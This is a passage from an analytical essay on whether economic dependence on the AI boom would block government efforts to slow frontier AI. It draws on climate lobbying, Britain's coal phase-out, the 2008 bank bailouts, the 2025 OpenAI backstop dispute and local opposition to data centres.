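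Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, explains that the $60 billion is about 13% of $467 billion, which earlier research had estimated as the worldwide cost of climate damage from the bill's failure.

The 13-point estimate depends on the model, since nobody could observe the same Congress without lobbyists. It also covers a single bill, which had other problems. Senator Ted Kennedy's death cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama put health care first. Meng and Rode estimate that the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing if no company had lobbied on it.

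A broader study, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015), found a much smaller effect. It estimated that lobbying changed the average chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points across 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. But 72% of those policies never got out of committee. The energy sector spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years, less than companies later spent on Waxman–Markey alone. The two results are compatible if lobbying has little effect on most proposals but a much larger one on the rare bill that threatens a whole industry.

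Kang's figures also explain why companies pay for such small effects. If no one else lobbied, a group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points. The average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group, so that change was worth about $6 million.

A law that slowed frontier AI would be closer to Waxman–Markey than to the average energy policy. If the companies that stand to lose are again the more effective lobbyists, Nvidia could achieve more with each dollar it spends on lobbying than the developers who asked for restraint. Meng and Rode could not tell why the companies that expected to lose from Waxman–Markey lobbied more effectively. Those companies may have organised more easily, or known more about how the bill would affect them.

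They suggested giving more free pollution permits to the companies that would lose from a climate bill, which emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* describes as a way to raise the bill's chances. A government that limited AI training could try something similar by buying computing power for hospitals and universities, which would replace some of the chip sellers' lost orders. Taxpayers would have to pay for this, and the companies might make threats to get more.

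### How Britain gave up coal power

Britain opened the world's first coal-fired power station in 1882 and closed its last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, on 30 September 2024. Coal's share of British electricity fell from 39% in 2012 to about 7% in 2017 and 2% in 2019, according to Mayo (2024) in *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out*.

Substitutes made it possible for Britain to give up coal quickly. Between 2012 and 2023 the share of electricity from wind and solar power rose from 6% to 34%, while total demand fell by 16%. Existing gas stations with capacity to spare also helped. Their output jumped by 43% between 2015 and 2016, in the middle of coal's steepest fall. Mayo says that Britain managed without switching to gas, because gas stations generated about as much in 2023 as in 2012, but comparing only those two years leaves out that jump.

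The government also made coal more expensive. In 2013 it set a rising minimum price on carbon emissions, which added a British charge to the price power companies already paid under European rules. By 2015 that charge was about £18 a tonne. A coal-fired station emits roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a modern gas-fired one about 0.4, so the charge added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to the cost of one from gas. Stricter limits on air pollution then required expensive upgrades, which few owners wanted to make to stations that were mostly more than 40 years old.

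In 2015 the UK government promised to end coal power by 2025, and it later brought the deadline forward by a year. *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* (Lempriere, Evans and colleagues, 2024) lists this decade of notice as one of four main causes of the phase-out, along with alternatives to coal, an end to building new coal stations, and a price on pollution. The notice let companies run down old stations instead of repairing them. Many of the owners also had gas-fired power stations or wind farms, and Drax, the largest coal station, switched to burning wood. These companies had alternatives that a coal miner in Bełchatów lacks.

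Jobs were a smaller obstacle than they would once have been. British coal mines employed more than a million people in 1920, about 200,000 before the miners' strike of 1984–85, and about 6,000 by 2012. Cheap imports, North Sea gas and pit closures had removed most of those jobs, badly hurting mining towns, before climate policy had much effect. By 2012 Britain was importing most of the coal it burned, so many of the miners whose coal it stopped buying lived in Russia, Colombia or the United States and could not vote in British elections.

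Britain is therefore weak evidence that a government can close an industry while hundreds of thousands of people still work in it, because the country's economic dependence on coal had largely gone before the government acted. In terms of jobs, the American AI industry looks more like British coal in 2012 than in 1920, since it employs few people for its size and imports much of its equipment. But British coal power stations never supported share prices and pensions across the whole country, as AI companies now do in the United States.

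### How long AI assets last

Chips and the servers that hold them account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Technology companies usually assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. Many are worth replacing sooner, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Seto and colleagues note that people also replace ordinary computers long before they stop working.

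Buildings and power stations last for decades, but they are easier to use for something else. A data centre can run ordinary websites, and a gas power station built for AI can supply homes if it has a connection to the grid. A remote power station with no connection would lose most of its value in an AI slowdown, so its owner would have more reason to fight one.

Electricity contracts can outlast several generations of chips. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor that its owner planned to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A company that must pay for power whether or not it uses it has a reason to keep its data centres busy, though it may be able to resell the power. The supplier also has a reason to want the buyer to succeed.

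The most durable lock-in may come from how businesses reorganise their work. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that a system becomes infrastructure when others arrange their practices around it and can't replace it without serious disruption. If an insurer lets an AI model handle its claims, after a few years it may have no staff who remember how to do the work. The insurer would then fight to keep its current model, but not necessarily to get a better one.

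The longer equipment lasts, the more slowly a company's stock of it shrinks once the company stops buying. Suppose a company buys the same number of chips every year and each lasts exactly five years. If it stops buying, a fifth of its original stock wears out each year, so 60% remains after two years. An electricity company that normally replaces one fortieth of its power stations each year would still have 95% of them two years after it stopped replacing them.

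But AI companies have been buying more chips every year, so most of their chips are new. Suppose a company doubles its purchases annually, buying 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million chips over five years, or 31 million in total. After two years without purchases, it has lost only the oldest 3 million and still has 90%.

| Years without purchases | Chips left, after steady purchases | Chips left, after purchases that doubled yearly | Power stations left |
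|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 40% | 77% | 92.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% | 90% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

Chips therefore create weaker lock-in than power stations, but this is hard to see in the first few years of a boom. A government that gave five years' notice of a limit would strand none of the chips already in use, whereas Britain gave ten years' notice on coal, and even that worked mainly because its coal stations were old. But five years is a long time in AI, and ten years' notice would be useless against the kind of danger that Amodei feared within six to twelve months.

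Short lifetimes also make the chip sellers' income fragile. An oil company can keep selling petrol to the owners of existing cars even if nobody buys a new one, but Nvidia earns most of its money from new chips. In the example of doubling purchases, suppose a government lets the company replace worn-out chips but not add any. The company bought 16 million chips last year but needs only 1 million this year, so sales fall by 94% even though every data centre is still full.

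That is close to the total loss that Colgan and colleagues expect owners to fight hardest against. Chip sellers would therefore have a strong reason to resist a freeze from the start, even though the country would have lost little of its computing power. By the third or fourth year of a complete ban on purchases, hospitals and businesses would be short of computing power for models they already used, and they would probably join the chip sellers in asking the government to lift the ban.

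### Who would gain from slower AI

Owners of wind farms profit when a government restricts coal, because customers still need electricity. If a government capped frontier training, the companies most like them would be those selling models no better than the cap allows. Developers that had fallen behind, such as Meta, and the owners of existing data centres might also gain. But these companies hope to profit from better models later, so they can't be relied on to support a cap.

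Workers have a clearer interest in slowing AI. Colgan and colleagues count labour as an asset, and a translator's or programmer's skills may lose most of their value if AI keeps improving. Such workers are numerous but scattered across many employers, which makes it hard for them to organise, as Olson described. Those with strong unions have done better. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but the agreement covered only one industry and did not slow AI's development.

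Publishers and record companies own copyrights that AI could make less valuable, and they can afford lawyers. But many of them want payment more than a slowdown. News Corp, for example, licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024. A publisher that sells such a licence has a reason to want the AI company to prosper.

Insurers have pressed for climate action because they pay for storm damage, and they might also have to pay for attacks by AI agents. But they can protect themselves by raising prices or excluding such attacks from their policies. Large investment funds hold shares in nearly everything, so a catastrophe would hurt them badly. But a slowdown would also hurt them, and sooner, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market.

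Almost everyone owns something that an AI catastrophe would destroy. Owners of coastal property were in a similar position with climate change in the 1980s and early 1990s. The threat was distant and uncertain, and most owners did not organise, so environmental groups did most of the campaigning. People began to act on their own behalf once they could see the damage. They might not have as much time to respond to AI if the first serious damage is also very large.

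A government policy can sometimes create businesses that have a reason to defend it. Germany passed a law that made it profitable to invest in renewable power, and the new companies then lobbied to keep the law. When the older power companies tried and failed to overturn it, investors became more confident and built faster, as Seto and colleagues describe. Rules requiring outside testing of AI models would similarly create a testing industry with a reason to defend them. But because testing companies would profit from each new model they tested, they would be more likely to defend the tests than a limit on how many models companies could build.

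## Finance: protection during the boom, rules after the crash

A country can replace its coal power stations over ten years, but a large bank can collapse in days and cause healthy businesses to fail. Its depositors can't pay wages or suppliers, the banks that lent to it lose money, and frightened savers elsewhere empty their accounts. Governments therefore often rescue large banks, even badly run ones. A bank they are afraid to let collapse is called "too big to fail", a phrase that spread after American regulators saved Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, in 1984.

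A company can borrow more cheaply if lenders expect the government to rescue it, even if the rescue never comes. Suppose lenders want to earn 4% on average, and a company has a 5% chance each year of going bankrupt and repaying nothing. They have to charge it about 9.5%. If they believe the government would repay them in half of such bankruptcies, they can charge about 6.7%. On $10 billion of debt, the company saves about $280 million a year, although nobody has promised it a rescue. Cheaper borrowing helps it grow, which makes a rescue more likely.

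### The terms of the 2008 rescue

In autumn 2008, after losses on American mortgages had spread through the financial system, the American and British governments put public money into their banks. Both wanted healthy banks to take the money as well as weak ones, but only the American government succeeded. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke (2014) attribute the difference to where the banks earned their income.

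On 13 October Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept $125 billion between them. The chairman of Wells Fargo objected that his bank didn't need the money. Paulson warned him that regulators might declare the bank short of capital, and the chairman signed. Wells Fargo could not defy its regulators because its future depended on the American market. HSBC could refuse the British government because it earned most of its revenue outside Britain, and Britain's plan for an industry-wide rescue failed.

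Britain ended up with shares mainly in its weakest banks. It put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland and eventually got back about £10 billion less than that. The US Treasury put $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion, so Culpepper argues that American taxpayers shared in the gains, even if most voters don't know it. The American profit looks smaller after accounting for risk, since a private investor would have demanded a much higher return for lending to banks during a panic.

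Both governments rescued their banks because they feared a collapse, but the American banks couldn't choose the terms. A company therefore has less structural power over a government when it also depends on that government's market. OpenAI, Anthropic and the hyperscalers have their headquarters, most of their engineers and many of their customers in the United States. This makes their position more like Wells Fargo's when they deal with Washington, and more like HSBC's when they deal with London or Brussels.

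Woll (2016) instead attributes the differences between countries to whether their banks could act together. In her comparison of bank rescues, finance did best where the banks failed to organise a joint response and left the rescue to the government. Where banks could organise, governments could ask them to share the cost. On this account, an AI industry in trouble might get better terms by doing nothing than by lobbying.

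### Prosecutors and large banks

Size may also have protected banks from criminal charges. When HSBC settled money-laundering accusations for $1.92 billion in December 2012, the Justice Department prosecuted neither the bank nor any of its employees (American Banker). The following March, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had grown so large that "it does become difficult to prosecute them". He said the warning that charges might hurt the national or even the world economy had "an inhibiting impact". He also said there had been no prosecutions because it was hard to prove that what the banks had done was illegal (Childress, 2013, *Holder*).

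In May Holder said that people had misconstrued him and that banks were "not too big to jail" (Breslow, 2013, *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on "Too Big To Jail"*). His retraction is hard to believe in HSBC's case. In 2016 Republican staff of a House committee, working from internal government records, reported that the department's leaders had rejected a recommendation to prosecute the bank because they feared for the financial system. The staff had a partisan motive for publishing this, but their account matches Holder's original statement, which he made under no obvious pressure.

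The fear that convicting a large bank would cause a panic was probably exaggerated. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2014, and the parent companies of Citibank and JPMorgan did so in 2015. Regulators had arranged for the banks to keep operating, and no panic followed. The size of the banks mattered less once the government found a punishment that would not endanger the economy. This is some reason to expect that AI companies will also find it harder to escape restraints that do little economic damage than restraints that do a lot.

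### Why rules follow crashes

Banks faced lighter rules before the 2008 crash than after it, and this is an old pattern. Stuart Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997) reviewed 300 years of English and American rules on trading shares and bonds, and found that most of the major ones came right after crashes.

English prices fell in six periods between 1720 and the early 1770s. Parliament considered new rules six times, each during a fall or soon after one. The falls and the year after each cover a little under half of the period, so if the timing had been random, the chance of all six occurring in those years would have been roughly one in a hundred. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, after a crash that year, and Congress passed the federal securities acts soon after the crash of 1929.

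Banner's explanation begins with a suspicion of speculators that has hardly changed since the 1690s. People complain that traders manipulate prices, influence politicians, and waste money and labour. These complaints have little effect while prices are rising because so many people are making money, but when prices fall, many of the market's defenders become its critics. The demand for regulation therefore exists before a crash, and the crash removes much of the resistance to it.

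Something similar could happen with AI. More than half of Americans already favoured slowing it in September 2026, when millions of them were gaining from AI shares.

Banner calls this a general trend and allows for exceptions. By his dates, the long fall of 1758 to 1762 led to no proposals. The Bubble Act is a stronger exception, because Parliament passed it in June 1720, while shares in the South Sea Company were still rising. The Act restricted the founding of new companies, and many historians think the South Sea Company wanted it to keep investors' money away from rivals. This fits Stigler's argument that industries often seek regulation, and it suggests that rules written during a boom may be the ones the biggest companies favor.

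### From light rules to Dodd-Frank and back

In 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act separated ordinary banking from most dealing in securities. Congress removed much of that barrier in 1999, near the top of a boom, and the next year it kept regulators from overseeing most privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as mortgages). Vanderbilt Law School blames the end of Glass-Steagall for creating the conditions for the 2008 financial crisis. Others dispute this because Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy began the worst of the panic, was an investment bank that the old law would have allowed.

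The Dodd-Frank Act followed in July 2010, almost two years after Lehman failed. It required large banks to pass yearly tests of whether they could survive a severe recession and to plan for their own bankruptcy. It also limited how they could trade with their own money and created an agency to protect borrowers. The strictest supervision applied to banks with more than $50 billion in assets.

In 2018, with the economy growing and the crisis ten years past, Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. Some Democrats voted for the change, and regulators kept the power to apply tougher rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked for a higher threshold, then grew to about $209 billion. It failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Signature Bank failed the same weekend and First Republic in May. In its review,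 the Federal Reserve blamed slow supervisors and Silicon Valley Bank's managers, but also the looser standards adopted after 2018.

Strict rules did not follow this time. The government guaranteed every deposit at the first two banks, including those far above the insurance limit, and the panic ended quickly. In July 2023, regulators proposed requiring large banks to fund themselves with more of their owners' money. The banks fought the plan with television advertisements. In 2024, regulators offered to cut the increase roughly in half, but they had not adopted it when the administration changed. The rescue's success may have weakened support for reform, because depositors who lost nothing had little reason to campaign for it.

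Enforcement can weaken even if the law stays the same. In Canada, action against securities offenders rose after the 2008 crisis and fell in later years, according to research described by Oxford Law Blogs (2018). Even if an AI crash led to strict rules, they might not last. Congress took eight years to loosen Dodd-Frank, but AI companies would probably regain their money and influence faster than banks did if better models brought investors back.

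### Safer banks and smaller banks

Economic dependence can also be a reason to regulate. Governments watch banks more closely than furniture makers because everyone else needs the banks to work. West (2026) applied this reasoning to AI in Senate testimony in June, arguing that the industry was concentrating risk in the economy whether or not there was a bubble. If the country can't do without AI spending, as Sacks says, that is also a reason to supervise the companies that do the spending.

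But much of this supervision makes an industry safer without making it smaller. Suppose a bank lends $100, of which its owners supply $4 and depositors $96. If $5 of the loans go bad, the owners lose their whole stake and the depositors lose $1. If a rule makes the owners supply $10, the same loss leaves them with $5 and the depositors lose nothing. The bank can still lend $100, though its owners may earn less on each dollar they put in. JPMorgan's assets roughly doubled between 2010 and 2024, under Dodd-Frank.

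In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its controls. The bank's staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The limit lasted more than seven years. It resembles what Amodei wants for frontier AI, where companies would advance only as fast as they could make their models safe. The Fed needed no new law, and the economy was healthy when it acted. However, other banks could lend to the customers Wells Fargo turned away, so the limit did little economic harm, whereas a freeze on every bank at once would have done more.

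If hospitals and insurers come to rely on a few AI models, a government has good reason to require backups, protection against hackers and enough cash to keep the models running through a bankruptcy. These requirements would not delay a more capable model by much. They might increase demand for AI, as deposit insurance made people more willing to trust banks with their savings. Regulation of AI can therefore increase while AI development speeds up.

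### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for AI infrastructure, a promise to cover losses if borrowers could not repay. She described a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). After an outcry, she said that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that her choice of words had "muddied the point" (Storyboard18).

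Sacks replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. In a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, he wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that "if one fails, others will take its place". Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that made bad decisions (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). By 7 November officials were saying that the idea was not being considered, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

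In a letter of 18 November, which the Senate Banking Committee published, Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to rescue it.

Six days later Sacks wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "A reversal would risk recession. We can’t afford to go backwards." In *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, Marcus wrote that this seemed to be laying the groundwork for a bailout and wondered what had changed in 18 days. According to Asianet Newsable, Sacks replied that this reading puzzled him because he had already opposed a bailout and did not believe one was needed.

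His two positions are compatible. If one developer goes bankrupt, its customers can switch to a competitor and someone will buy its chips. But if investors abandon all the developers at once, no competitor is left to take over, a problem economists sometimes call "too many to fail". In September 2008 the American government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, then rescued the insurer AIG a day later because the whole system seemed to be at risk. A promise to let a single company fail is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do in a general collapse.

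Sacks had also supported emergency government help before, when he publicly urged officials in March 2023 to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, where many technology start-ups kept their money. He could fairly say that this protected the bank's customers and not its shareholders, who lost their investment. But an AI rescue might work the same way, with the government protecting a data centre's lenders and letting its owners lose their investment.

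Opposition to a bailout was unusually broad. Quartz noted that it united the White House with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and that anger over the 2008 rescues still troubled politicians. In *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) argued that nothing in technology is too big to fail and that failure is one of Silicon Valley's key traits. A year later, as Nvidia's shares tumbled, watchdog groups urged lawmakers to rule out any rescue in advance, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026).

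This hostility might change the form of government help without preventing it. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 Open Markets Institute report by Matthew Scherer, uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as buying shares or guaranteeing loans, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or legal obligations. An exemption from AI safety law would be a covert bailout. A government that had ruled out bailouts might still find it tempting, because it would cost the Treasury nothing and attract less anger than giving money to OpenAI.

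Scherer also finds that companies seeking a rescue usually claim that they are important and that they deserve help, often as innocent victims of an outside shock. A sudden government cap on frontier training would give AI companies grounds to claim they deserve help. Investors who lost money could blame the government for the crash and ask it for compensation, which is another reason to announce such a cap well ahead if the danger allows it.

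### How an AI crash could spread

Pressure for a rescue would depend on who lost money. Scherer argues that the collapse of technology companies, unlike that of banks, would not pose a comparable risk to the rest of the financial system. The same institute, Open Markets Institute, later took a gloomier view in *Brace for Impact*, published with the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform in October 2026. The report describes weaknesses in finance that could turn an AI crash into the next financial crisis. The institute campaigns against corporate power, so it has reason to argue both that technology companies do not deserve a rescue and that they are dangerous. Still, both claims can be true if the companies' collapse would endanger the financial system only by bringing down their lenders.

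The main concern in the October report is debt. According to the report, as quoted in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026), financiers are repackaging speculative data centre debt and selling it to pension funds, university endowments and other institutions, much as they once did with risky mortgages. If an AI developer can't pay for the computing power it has ordered, the data centre's owner loses its tenant and can't repay its loans. The investors holding those loans then take losses and may have to sell other assets to raise cash, which lowers the value of those assets for people who never invested in AI.

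Repackaging can make such debt look safer than it is. Suppose an investment is backed by loans to ten data centres, each with a 5% chance of losing its tenant, and the safest slice loses money only if three or more centres lose their tenants. The chance of that is about 1.2% if the tenants are unrelated companies, but 5% if all ten centres have the same tenant. Before 2008, many investors underestimated this risk in mortgages because they assumed that house prices would not fall everywhere together. Data centres depend on only a few large tenants, whose fortunes rise and fall with the same expectations about AI.

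The stock market has a similar weakness. According to Scherer, the eight most valuable American technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500's value in March 2026. At the peak of the dot-com boom, the top eight made up 15%. About 60% of Americans own shares, compared with 10% in 1929, so a crash would directly affect more people, though most own little.

Vanderbilt University's *After the AI Crash* (2026) agrees that opaque financing could make a crash more like 2008 than the end of the dot-com boom, though Bivens was less worried about the debt. A government would have less room to respond if a crash came on top of another shock. In an article about a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, Fortune (2026) reported that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had cut world oil supply by more than 10 million barrels a day, a bigger disruption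 than in 1973 or 1979.

The October report also accuses the Trump administration of removing financial safeguards while the boom lasts, as Banner would have predicted. Light financial rules could also make AI harder to restrain. If they let pension funds hold more AI debt, a training cap would hurt more people.

### What might follow

A government that rescued AI companies could attach conditions. Culpepper and Reinke's account suggests that Washington would have the power to insist on them, since the companies could not easily leave. The rescue of the carmakers is a precedent. In early 2009, when General Motors and Chrysler were surviving on federal loans, the government forced out GM's chief executive. That May, the major carmakers accepted much stricter national fuel economy standards and dropped their lawsuits against similar state rules. The rescued industry could hardly refuse, but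 the companies also wanted one national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules, as AI companies do now.

Washington could similarly require AI companies to accept outside evaluators or limits on the pace of development in return for a loan. It might prefer not to, because after lending them billions it would want them to earn enough to repay it. Officials who wanted safety conditions would have to draft them beforehand, since governments can arrange rescues in a single weekend.

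Financial rules that leave AI development alone seem more likely. Politicians tend to regulate whatever they think caused the losses. After the dot-com crash and the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened accounting and auditing but did not slow the internet. The proposals already before Congress are similar. In June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) described a bill that would collect data on AI-related debt and have a council of financial regulators report on how an AI shock could spread. The bill could prevent a panic without delaying AI development.

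Others hope for broader reforms. Asad Ramzanali, who wrote Vanderbilt's report, wants a Glass-Steagall for AI, utility-style regulation and a new agency. *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026) presents his view that a crash would be a significant opportunity to reform the technology sector. Ramzanali also warns that Congress shelves broad reforms when it is in a hurry, so he wants lawmakers to prepare them now. Warren made much the same case in remarks in April (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). These reforms mainly target market power and financial risk, though a new agency could later address the dangers of advanced models.

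A weakened industry might also accept safety rules it had resisted. Its shares would be worth less, it would have less money for politics, and fewer voters would fear for their savings, much as Block and Banner would expect. But a crash could also persuade people that AI had been overhyped, and a senator who decides AI was mostly a bubble will see little need to guard against superintelligence. Safety rules would have the best chance if the crash followed a serious AI accident, because voters would then blame the companies for the harm as well as the losses.

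A crash would also slow AI without any regulation. Developers that depend on investors' money would have to cut experiments, and suppliers would cancel plans for new factories. The delay might be shorter than the fall in share prices suggests, because the chips would still exist and surviving companies could buy them cheaply. The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but the share of American adults using the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two thirds in 2005. Companies later used fibre-optic cables that bankrupt firms had laid.

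Regulation passed in a slump would add less delay than the same regulation passed in a boom. Suppose Congress caps training runs at four times the computing power of today's largest. If companies were quadrupling the computing power of their largest runs every year, they would reach the cap in one year, but if a crash had slowed that growth to 60% a year, they would take about three. The cap would be easy to pass because it wouldn't restrict anyone during those three years. It would take effect in practice just as the industry recovered, when companies would again have the money to fight it and, as in 2018, memories of the crash would have begun to fade.

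## How the boom feeds its own opposition

A crash can turn voters against an industry, but AI spending also creates opposition while it is still rising. The same spending that raises GDP and share prices pays for data centers that need land, water and a lot of electricity, and many of the people who live near them own few of the shares. More spending therefore increases both dependence and backlash, so the fifth premise, that dependence outweighs backlash, holds only if dependence grows faster.

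### Power bills and other grievances

Electricity is the most common complaint. In late October 2026, the pollster TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centres, in a poll that OpenAI paid for. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 23% named higher bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bills.

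Whether a data centre raises other customers' bills depends on who pays for the equipment it needs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so its fixed cost is $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 million. If the existing power lines can carry the extra power, the fixed cost falls to $83 per megawatt-hour and everyone's bill goes down. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on lines and power stations and charges all its customers for them, the fixed cost rises to $117. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that customers pay for the improvements and developers don't.

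Growing electricity demand has been linked to both lower and higher power costs. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that growth in a state's demand had tended to lower its average electricity prices in recent years. But the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, estimated that existing and expected data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough capacity for 2025–26. The first finding comes mostly from years when many grids had spare capacity, so it may not hold for the next few years.

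Water is a local problem more than a national one. The Berkeley laboratory estimates that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. The country takes more than that from its rivers and wells every two hours, but data centres can still strain supplies in a dry county with one aquifer. Clayton Tucker, whom Texans elected agriculture commissioner in November, said that ranchers everywhere worried about their dwindling supplies, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

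Phones and computers cost more partly because data centres compete for the same memory chips. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three big makers of memory, announced that it would close its consumer brand to concentrate on larger customers. Prices also rose because chipmakers had cut production after an earlier slump. Higher device prices have produced less organised opposition than power bills, perhaps because there are no public hearings where people can object to them.

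Resentment over who profits is harder to measure. The richest fifth of households own most of the shares, and researchers at the Brookings Institution, cited by Bove, found that the local benefits of a typical large data centre decline substantially once it is built. Fear of losing jobs to AI adds to the hostility. Fear of paying for a bailout presumably does too, though it was not among the leading worries in TrueDot's survey. Some of the anger is about being ignored. In the same survey, 28% said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

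### What people favour

More Americans favour slowing AI than oppose it, but the figures vary with the question. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed just over 3,000 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, and found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Neither result shows how many would accept the trade-off Sacks has in mind, which is a smaller pension or a recession in exchange for slower AI.

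Opposition to local data centres is stronger and better documented. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. A University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August found 65% opposed, including 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). NBC and CBS exit polls in November both found 76% opposed.

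Much of this opposition is to the location. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. So about a quarter of those voters opposed a data centre near them but not data centres in general, and would presumably be content if the developer built elsewhere.

Most shareholders probably oppose local data centres too, although they might be expected to mind less. CBS broke its results down by party and type of place, not by share ownership, but the totals allow a minimum to be calculated. About 60% of Americans own shares. If the same is true of voters, and every voter without shares opposes a local data centre, those voters account for 40 of the 76 percentage points of opposition. The other 36 must come from shareholders, so at least 60% of shareholders are opposed. The same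 calculation for slowing AI development gives a minimum of only 25% of shareholders in favour, so the polls are consistent with most shareholders opposing a slowdown.

An experiment suggests that owning shares can change how people vote. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters financial assets to trade for up to seven weeks (*Valuing Peace*, 2019). Those voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process, apparently because trading made them more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Americans who follow their AI shares closely might likewise become warier of a slowdown. The effect may be weaker for people who own Nvidia shares through a pension fund, since most of them rarely check their holdings.

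More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed July's letter requesting tools to slow the industry, which shows that people can work in it and still want restraint. Because they chose to sign, the letter is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

### What opponents have stopped

Local opposition blocked or delayed data center projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025, according to the *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. But the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), so the number of blocked or delayed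 projects did not rise every quarter as opposition groups multiplied.

Those figures combine delays and cancellations. Another research firm, Relae, counted only cancellations that followed community opposition. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally rejected seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) gives the highest estimate, based on public records and financial information up to early October.

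Voters have also begun to restrict data centres directly. In April 2026 Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the country's first such referendum and voted by about two to one to restrict future projects (Katzenberger's *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (2026)). Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June by 86% to 14%, which stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build (CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026)). On 3 November, supporters of restrictions won 46 of 47 local votes in ten states, by Lundry's count. Ballotpedia, which included fewer measures, counted 40 wins out of 41.

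Those landslides overstate national opposition, because most places never held a vote and those that did often had organised opponents already. Only about 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures. Measures against a specific project won an average of 79% of the vote, but procedural measures that didn't mention data centres averaged 51%. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four rezonings with about 80% of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

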